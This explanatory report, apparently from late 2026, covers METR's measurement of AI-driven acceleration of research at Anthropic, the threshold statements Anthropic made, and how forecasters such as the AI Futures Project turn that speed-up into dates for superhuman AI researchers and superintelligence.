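Researchers mainly use AI as an assistant. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life". The acceleration so far comes from people working with AI rather than from full recursive self-improvement.

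METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress within the next twelve months and found no evidence of a serious one in algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments or data. But its view changed several times as more information came in, and it has little confidence in the current version. The finding doesn't settle the dispute over whether experiments will hold back a software explosion, because a supply of chips that is adequate at twice the old pace could be far too small at ten times that pace.

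### Why twelvefold productivity gives only twofold progress

In October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar concerns about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, one of the company's regular assessments of the dangers of its models. It criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its answer options, and cited earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

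But the polls don't contradict the benchmark results. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates in three steps how much labor uplift would be needed to double the pace of progress. Labor uplift is how many times more productive researchers are with AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

Models improve through more training compute and better software. If training compute is growing no faster than before, software has to supply all the extra progress. If each used to contribute half, software progress must triple for the total to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it must become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

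Software progress in turn depends on both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so that the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of research labor. Researchers would then have to become 4 to 9 times as productive to make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, the required uplift is roughly 10.

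This is close to the 12 in the polls, but the match is weaker support than it seems, because the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If computing power's share is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill guess, the pace of software progress would be proportional to the cube root of labor, and the second step would require an uplift of 8 to 27 instead of 4 to 9. The calculation does show that a very large gain for individual researchers can go together with a modest one for the company.

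Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. This is a bigger gain than giving each researcher nine colleagues, because the colleagues would duplicate some of each other's work.

Records of what researchers produce are less subjective than polls but still need interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. He assumed that a line of code was as useful and as concise as before 2025, which is questionable if AI writes longer code than people do. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

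### What Anthropic itself has reported

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and the company has to judge whether it has reached that threshold. Cotra explains that Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs. By the time it reaches the threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

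Its public position changed quickly during the second half of 2026.

| Date | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of the same report | Central estimate just below 2; more than 2 is plausible |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | An acceleration of at least 1.5 |
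| Early November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on expected future models |

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements are compatible, because the system card covers a single model while the prospectus covers where the company expects its research to go. The policy allows Anthropic to rely on expectations as well as observations. The 10 November determination is therefore partly a forecast, and it doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

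The August report is harder to defend. METR read both the public and private versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. But in that version Anthropic also described its central estimate as more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

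In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. This is broadly consistent with METR's central figures, which imply that AI accelerated research by a factor of about 1.8. METR believes that AI's contribution was still growing in October.

On 5 November McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress, its position on the threshold, and new safety measures. The company stated its position in the prospectus five days later, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published some of the measures in an essay on 30 November, but neither document is the promised analysis.

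According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. Anthropic is postponing the start of its next large training run from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. The newsletter objects that nobody outside the company can verify the delay, and that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt from the wait as safety research.

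In September, Anthropic also introduced an R&D Automation Index, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index is an estimate of the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Extrapolating this trend, Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, calculates that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

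Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in how Claude judges its own role would carry over into the index. The index also measures Claude's share of the work rather than how much it speeds up research. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the acceleration that METR found would have to come from AI helping with work that people lead, which is how the staff described it.

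### OpenAI and tests of independent research

METR's study covers only Anthropic. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it says it is making strong progress, according to The Indian Express.

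AI would also need research taste to run the loop without people, and neither the AECI nor a count of merged code measures research taste well.

Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A second attempt at one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

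Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges were comparing the agents' work with their own. The models were also weaker than those Anthropic was using internally by October. But the result matches what METR heard at Anthropic. AI can do much of the work of running an experiment, but people still contribute a lot to choosing it and interpreting the results.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

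Doubling the pace of progress falls short of self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that the loop was still too weak for that. The technologist and writer Ramez Naam reached the same conclusion that month in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* and put the shortfall at a factor of 5 to 10. Both calculations came before METR's study, so they could not account for its findings on Anthropic's unreleased models.

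The growth equation offers a rough way to compare Naam's figure with METR's. To hold a steady pace while ideas get harder to find, research input has to keep growing, and twice the pace requires twice the growth. Let k be the share of that growth that AI progress itself supplies by making researchers more productive. People and chips supply the rest. If their numbers keep growing at the old rate, progress settles at

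new pace = old pace × 1/(1 − k)

When progress is twice as fast as before, people and chips supply half of the growth that research needs and AI supplies the other half, so k is 0.5. At k = 1, AI would supply all of it and the loop would sustain itself.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | k |
|---|---|---|
| Naam, loop 10 times too weak | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| Naam, loop 5 times too weak | 1.25 | 0.20 |
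| METR, low figure | 1.3 | 0.23 |
| METR, central figure | 2 | 0.50 |
| METR, high figure | 3 | 0.67 |

The rows for Naam treat his shortfall as the gap between the actual k and 1. The rows for METR assume that AI caused all of the acceleration. If AI caused only 80% of it, the central value of k falls to about 0.44. The value of k would be higher for software alone, because software must have sped up by more than overall progress did.

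On this reading, the shortfall is about 2 with METR's central figure, down from between 5 and 10. The loop stays below the threshold even with METR's high figure. METR's low figure is only slightly above the upper end of Naam's range, so the two estimates don't clearly conflict.

However, the formula assumes that the new pace has settled. A year of data cannot show that it has, because an acceleration that will fade would look much the same in its first year as one that will last. A one-time rise in productivity, for example, would speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5 and AI suddenly makes research input four times as large. The pace of progress doubles at once, then drifts back towards its old level as software gets two doublings ahead of where it would have been.

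METR's study changes the estimate of how fast progress is and how much of that speed is due to AI. It provides much less evidence on whether r, the returns to software research, exceeds 1. Calculating r from Anthropic's acceleration would require a reliable figure for research input, including labor uplift, and the Slack polls don't provide one. The study also doesn't settle how well extra thinking can replace experiments when the number of chips is fixed, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout.

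Future models will be a better test of how strong the loop is. If it is weak, the pace of Anthropic's progress should level off somewhat higher than before or slow down again. If the loop is close to sustaining itself, the pace should keep rising with each generation, even when the company adds people and chips no faster than before.

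## How do forecasters turn that speed-up into dates?

To turn a measured speed-up into a date for superintelligence, forecasters also have to estimate how far AI still has to go, how much faster research will get on the way, and how much harder the remaining ideas will be to find. The AI Futures Project has worked through these questions in more detail than most. It has changed its answers several times since April 2025, and some of the changes moved its dates by years.

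### The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. In one of its two endings, nobody slows AI development down and OpenBrain has superintelligence by December 2027.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) set out the calculation behind that pace in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assumed that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. The company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best human coder. The next milestone was the SAR, which in this early version had to meet the same requirements for all research tasks. Between the SAR and superintelligence, they added a "superintelligent AI researcher" (SIAR), whose lead over the company's best human researcher is twice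 that person's lead over the median one.

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need without AI help or extra chips. They also estimated how many times faster AI would make software research at the start and end of the step.

| Step | Time for people alone (median) | Research speed | Resulting time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
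| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

At 25 times the human pace, 19 years of work would take about nine months, and at 250 times it would take four weeks. The speed rises from 25 to 250 times during the step, so the step's length falls between those two figures. If the speed rises by the same percentage with each equal share of the work, the step takes 0.3 years, which matches the published figure.

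On these medians, about 118 years of human research fit into roughly nine months. The median for the whole takeoff is closer to a year because each step has a long tail of slow outcomes. The median date for superintelligence is therefore April 2028, four months later than in the scenario, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100.

The research speeds came from small surveys and guesswork. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways in which fast, cheap coding would help, such as catching bugs before they waste computing time and giving more chips to the most important project. They guessed a range for each, multiplied them to get 5.8, and settled on 5.

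The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for the SAR, which they rejected as too high. They started again from researchers who work 30 times as fast but have only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own time. They informally polled six AI safety researchers, adjusted the result downwards, and estimated that this would make research 7 times as fast. They then multiplied by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for making every copy as good as the best researcher, and reduced the total because copies share blind spots, which gave 26. A separate survey of five current or former employees of AI companies led to 24, so they chose 25.

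The 19 years came from a calculation about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it takes ten years of research to reach an automated median researcher and five more to reach the SAR. Going from 10 years to 15 is about 0.58 of a doubling. The gap between the SAR and the SIAR is twice as large, so it takes 1.17 doublings, which bring the total from 15 years to 34. If the SAR had needed ten extra years instead of five, the same formula would have given 60 years instead of 19.

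The one-year takeoff is therefore a numerical estimate that relies heavily on intuition, according to a December 2025 disclaimer on the page. The later steps are the most doubtful because they require AI to become far better than any person at choosing experiments, and no one has data on research ability at that level. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was room for at least a thousandfold improvement. Their 80% interval for how long people would need to complete the last step without AI ran from 2.4 years to a million years.

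### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive, which the takeoff forecast didn't do. It drew on METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Timelines Forecast* extrapolated the trend in time horizons until the tasks seemed long enough to require a superhuman coder.

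In December 2025 the project replaced both forecasts with one simulation, the AI Futures Model. Its main inputs are the leading company's computing power, its human workforce, and the current abilities of AI at coding and research taste. The simulation then repeats a loop:

1. Training compute and software efficiency determine how capable the company's AI is.
2. That capability determines how much coding the AI can do and how good its research taste is.
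3. Coding, taste, human staff and computing power for experiments determine the pace of research.
4. Research improves the software, with each improvement harder to find than the last, and the loop starts again.

A forecaster chooses a range for each uncertain quantity. A program draws a value from each range, uses those values to simulate one possible future, and repeats the process many times. The model's probability that a milestone arrives by a given date is the share of simulated futures in which it does.

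Forecasters then adjust the result using their own judgement. In December, Lifland moved his median estimate for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

The dates depended heavily on how the time-horizon trend continued. The project preferred a curve in which each doubling comes sooner than the last, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon. With a constant doubling time, Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder became five years later, 2034. With a constant doubling time of about four months, the faster rate seen since 2024, the date was 2030. He was also unsure what time horizon would be enough for an automated coder, and wondered whether it was a month or a hundred years.

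After the automated coder arrives, the speed of takeoff depends mostly on research taste, because a company with unlimited coding can still run only a limited number of experiments. The project asked whether better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one in the takeoff model for *AI 2027*, but 1.2 times as long in the new model's median case.

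If the first doubling takes two months, ten doublings take about six and a half months at a ratio of 0.7, but more than four years at 1.2. The new model still allowed for a fast takeoff, since the ratio was below 1 in 38% of simulations. It also included growth in computing power, which can keep research accelerating when taste alone would not.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

With Lifland's median parameters, the superhuman coder arrives about five years later in the new model than in the old one. AI Futures Project attributed roughly one year of the difference to changed parameter estimates, one to slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and one to counting experiments as an input. It attributed the other two to a weaker effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated.

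That weaker effect came largely from correcting a mistake. The old model had unintentionally left out diminishing returns, so AI that doubled the pace of research would keep software improving twice as fast forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived.

Lifland's median estimate for the arrival of TED-AI, AI that can do virtually all intellectual work, was 2031 when *AI 2027* appeared. He moved it to 2033 in July 2025, after outside criticism led to fixes in the timelines model and he saw evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers down. By November 2025 it was 2035.

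Press coverage exaggerated the change by comparing the project's old most likely year with its new medians. Longterm Wiki's summary of a January 2026 clarification lists the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent among the outlets that did this. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while he and his colleagues were writing the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

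In 2026 the forecast dates began to move earlier. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, changed its dates only slightly but changed its method a lot. It gave most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers, and less to time horizons and company revenue.

The simplest method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the forecast date is spring 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which the project derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, it is late 2027.

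The project also compared events with its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and judged that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. The project's model now also included the time needed to train a new AI before a company can benefit from better software, which made its predicted takeoff slower.

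In August the forecasters also agreed to estimate what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Until then, some had assumed this and others hadn't thought much about it, so comparisons between forecasts from before and after August are less exact.

### Converting METR's result into an input

Three months later, the project got a measurement of the acceleration itself from METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues needed only the part of it caused by AI, because that is what their model simulates.

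METR's index showed progress at 1.9 times the old pace, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it added 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Adding the original pace of 1 gives 1.72, which Lifland and colleagues round to 1.7.

A speed-up of 1.7 put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August the project had judged reality to be somewhat behind the scenario, but that comparison used a broad set of measures, including benchmarks, revenue and computing power. Part of the reversal may therefore reflect the change in measures rather than three months of progress.

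### Six routes to a date

Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of the SAR in six ways.

| Method | What goes in | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, extrapolated linearly | The recent pace of progress, held constant | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Staff's own estimates, extrapolated exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
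| Uplift per point on the capabilities index | The growing effect of each point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | The assumption that software alone produces an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

In August, Lifland and Kokotajlo both estimated that the best researcher at a company, thanks to better research taste, gets about four times as much value from each experiment as the median one. The linear method estimates where AI stands on this scale and when it will reach the level of the best researchers if progress continues at its recent pace. The two dates differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters.

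A new test called TasteVal offers some independent evidence. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), it compared AI with 24 human experts on eight tasks from real AI development. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the human baseline, and taste scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, AI could cross a fourfold gap in six months, if TasteVal and the project's scale measure the same thing. They probably don't quite, because TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problem to work on.

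**Labor uplift.** Extending the staff's estimates gives the latest of the six dates. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential curve may understate growth, but that the estimates may be too high. METR has a low opinion of the Slack polls, which is a good reason to give this method little weight as evidence for either an earlier or a later date.

**Automation levels.** The share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. A straight line through the two figures reaches 100% in about February 2028. An S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle and flattens near the top, reaches 99% by about June 2027. The project's estimate of late 2027 lies between these dates. However, an AI that leads tasks under human supervision isn't necessarily a SAR, and the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate.

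Each extra point on the capabilities index seems to raise the speed of software research by a larger factor than the point before. Lifland and colleagues assume that this factor keeps rising in a straight line. If the staff's estimates of past speed-ups are accurate, the SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the whole speed-up happened within twelve months, so the trend is steeper and the date moves to July.

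Tom Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, so the SAR has to arrive in 2027. But the model applies only if AI can produce an intelligence explosion through software alone, which is one of the main points in dispute. It shows how soon an explosion could happen, but doesn't estimate how likely one is.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them depend on METR's estimate, on reports from Anthropic's staff, or on both. If Anthropic's acceleration turns out to be smaller or to have other causes, several of the dates would move later together.

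### Why the filtered model gives February

For the last method, Lifland and colleagues kept the AI Futures Model as it was but discarded simulations that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for the SAR was February 2027, three months after they published the update.

The filtered model predicts earlier dates than the linear method partly because its AI starts closer to the goal. Only simulations with unusually capable AI can reach a speed-up of 1.7 so soon. In the median simulation of this group, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The filtered model also lets AI accelerate research further after November, whereas the linear method holds the pace constant.

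The date moves later when the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because many that match only the November figure grow faster than the May figure allows. With that May figure, AI's contribution above the original pace grows from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. A simulation that started from 1.1 in May would have its contribution grow from 0.1 to 0.7, doubling about every 2.1 months, and would probably reach the SAR sooner.

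February is probably the least reliable of the six dates. The filter can only explain the data with factors that are in the model. If something outside the model caused part of the acceleration, the filter would wrongly count it as better research taste or a stronger effect of automation, and the forecast of progress over the next few months would be too fast. The evidence on research taste in autumn 2026 was also mixed. TasteVal supports a high starting level, but METR found that people still contribute a lot to choosing experiments and interpreting results.

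### The November forecasts

After considering all the methods, every forecaster on the project's team expected the SAR to arrive in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown in both forecasts.

These were large changes for a group that had updated its forecasts less than three months earlier. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had given the SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August post noted that Kokotajlo had just lowered his estimate of the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%.

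The team published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought any errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

### A speed-up that the model had almost ruled out

In August, even the version of the model with Kokotajlo's parameters gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. The other forecasters' versions gave lower chances. Such a result should reduce trust in the model, although even a good model sometimes gives a low probability to something that happens.

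Suppose someone had been 90% confident that the model was sound, and gave a speed-up this large a 30% chance if it wasn't. If the speed-up were certain, their confidence should fall to about 55%. But METR's estimate is far from certain. At the low end of its range, AI would contribute a factor of only about 1.24, which would be much less surprising.

Other forecasters were surprised too. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two. He expected companies to run out of room to expand reinforcement learning as quickly as they had been.

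The project's first model probably exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. The new model corrected this in December 2025, but METR's result suggests that it overcorrected. Adding diminishing returns was still right, whatever the effect on the forecast date, but a model with a better structure can give worse predictions if its parameters are wrong.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in both the model's parameters and its structure, but reached no strong conclusion. This makes it risky to use the same model, even after filtering, to predict what comes next. A simple extrapolation has fewer parts that can be wrong, but it misses any change in pace.

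### Criticism from outside

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely endorses METR's findings but objects to the forecasts built on them. METR's study offers no evidence on whether an AI that can do all of AI research would soon match top experts at everything else. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often doubt this step, because training an AI for other fields may require data that is slow to collect.

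The objection is strong against the TED-AI forecast, where the project's model is roughest, and weaker against the SAR forecast. The project gives TED-AI a lower probability, which allows for some delay after the SAR, but not for the long delay that Tadepalli considers plausible.

He also argues that more computing power for experiments probably caused some of Anthropic's acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use chips separately from training. If AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80%, its contribution would be 1.45 times (1 + 0.5 × 0.9) rather than 1.7, and matching the simulations to the lower figure would probably give a later date. The redactions prevent outsiders from settling the question. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that METR's report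 "is missing too much".

Some people who take the risk seriously also thought the project had overstated its case. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that people were treating superintelligence that year as expected rather than merely possible.

Other critics compare the project's forecasts with what AI does in practice. Second Thoughts pointed out that an earlier grading of *AI 2027* put overall progress at 65% of the predicted pace, but uplift at only 17% of the predicted level. Benchmarks and data centres had raised the average, although uplift matters most for the feedback loop. One of the scenario's writers replied that company revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is evidence that AI is useful, but customers can pay for many things that don't speed up AI research. The August update attributed the low uplift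 figure partly to the project having lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI. He found that AI handled much shorter tasks in real work than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's time horizons implied. The length of task that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

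This is a serious problem for forecasts based on time horizons, but the project had already reduced its reliance on them in August. Naam's data also include little or nothing from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable figures. His findings and METR's could both be correct if Anthropic is ahead of the other companies, or if AI can double the pace of research while completing only short tasks without help. In the second case, people would still supply most of the judgement about longer projects, so extrapolating the speed-up could give too early a date for an AI that works without them.

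## How far apart are the estimates, and why?

Estimates for superintelligence, or something close to it, run from 2027 to about 2050, and a few prominent people say it is already here. The estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions, but they can still be about a decade apart when the questions match.

### What AI companies expect

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved his estimate forward during 2026. In May he put the chance that an AI could train a more powerful successor with no human involved at 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). He relied mainly on benchmark trends. In one Anthropic test, models had to speed up the training of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in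 April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

In October, Clark wrote that full RSI was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, NDTV reported. This may be a smaller change from his May estimate than it sounds. If the 30% he gave in May covered the period to the end of 2027, he was giving 2028 another 30%, so a shift of a few percentage points would be enough to make 2027 the more likely year.

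One of Clark's reasons was the rapid improvement on TasteVal, the test of research taste. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) notes that the three-month doubling time applies to how efficiently models use computing power for experiments. The quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no similar acceleration. Clark's other reason, a run of creative-looking results in mathematics, doesn't depend on this test.

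Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center". In a February 2026 interview, he said this was a few years away (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Zvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Amodei gave it a 90% chance within ten years.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects AGI "within the next couple years", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026).

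Many employees at the leading AI companies expect AI to automate their own jobs, but Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* found that their estimates of when this will happen vary widely.

### Independent researchers, sceptics and panels

Paul Christiano helped invent the training technique behind ChatGPT and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In November 2026 he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026). His two reasons were METR's study of Anthropic and how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science.

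In a lecture covered in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argued that October's advances in mathematics surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning sped up in the same way. He conceded that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, but it attracts far more investment. The comparison makes a sudden jump plausible but doesn't indicate when it would come. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano said that no quantitative model can estimate the risk of an AI takeover. His one-in-three figure seems to be a similar personal judgement.

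The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) existed by the end of 2028.

The best-known sceptics tend to reject other people's dates without offering their own. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, said in September that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). He favours systems that learn an internal model of the physical world. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus seriously doubts Musk's forecast that AI will be superhuman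 at everything digital by the end of 2027. He points out that machines still make things up and struggle with many tasks that people can do.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Its AGI question, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), sets a demanding test. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. Most of the panel must agree that such a system exists.

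The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065.

| Who | Date stated | Milestone | Estimate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI trains a stronger successor with no human involved | 30% by 2027, about 60% by end of 2028 | None reported |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | October 2026 | Full RSI becomes possible | 2027 more likely than 2028 | None reported |
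| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | 90% within ten years | None reported |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target, not a forecast |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | 2026 | AGI with uneven abilities | Within a couple of years | None reported |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2026 | AGI | Possible within five years | None reported |
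| Elon Musk | August 2026 | Superhuman at everything digital | By end of 2027 | None reported |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | Development doesn't slow |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | At least equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None reported |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 | None reported |
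| Yann LeCun | September 2026 | Human-like intelligence | No date; not through language models | None reported |
| Gary Marcus | September 2026 | Musk's milestone | Seriously doubts end of 2027 | None reported |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, as judged by the panel | Median 2050 | Arrival before 2100, which has an 80% chance |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, as judged by the panel | Median 2047 | Arrival before 2100, which has an 80% chance |
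| Survey of AI academics | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |

### Different milestones

People disagree most about whether superintelligence already exists, mostly because they define it differently. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Two days later, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said only that it was on its way (Imperatrice, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, 2026).

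LeCun replied that no AI can yet drive a car in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Neither example settles the matter, because a proof is only one intellectual task and driving is largely a physical skill.

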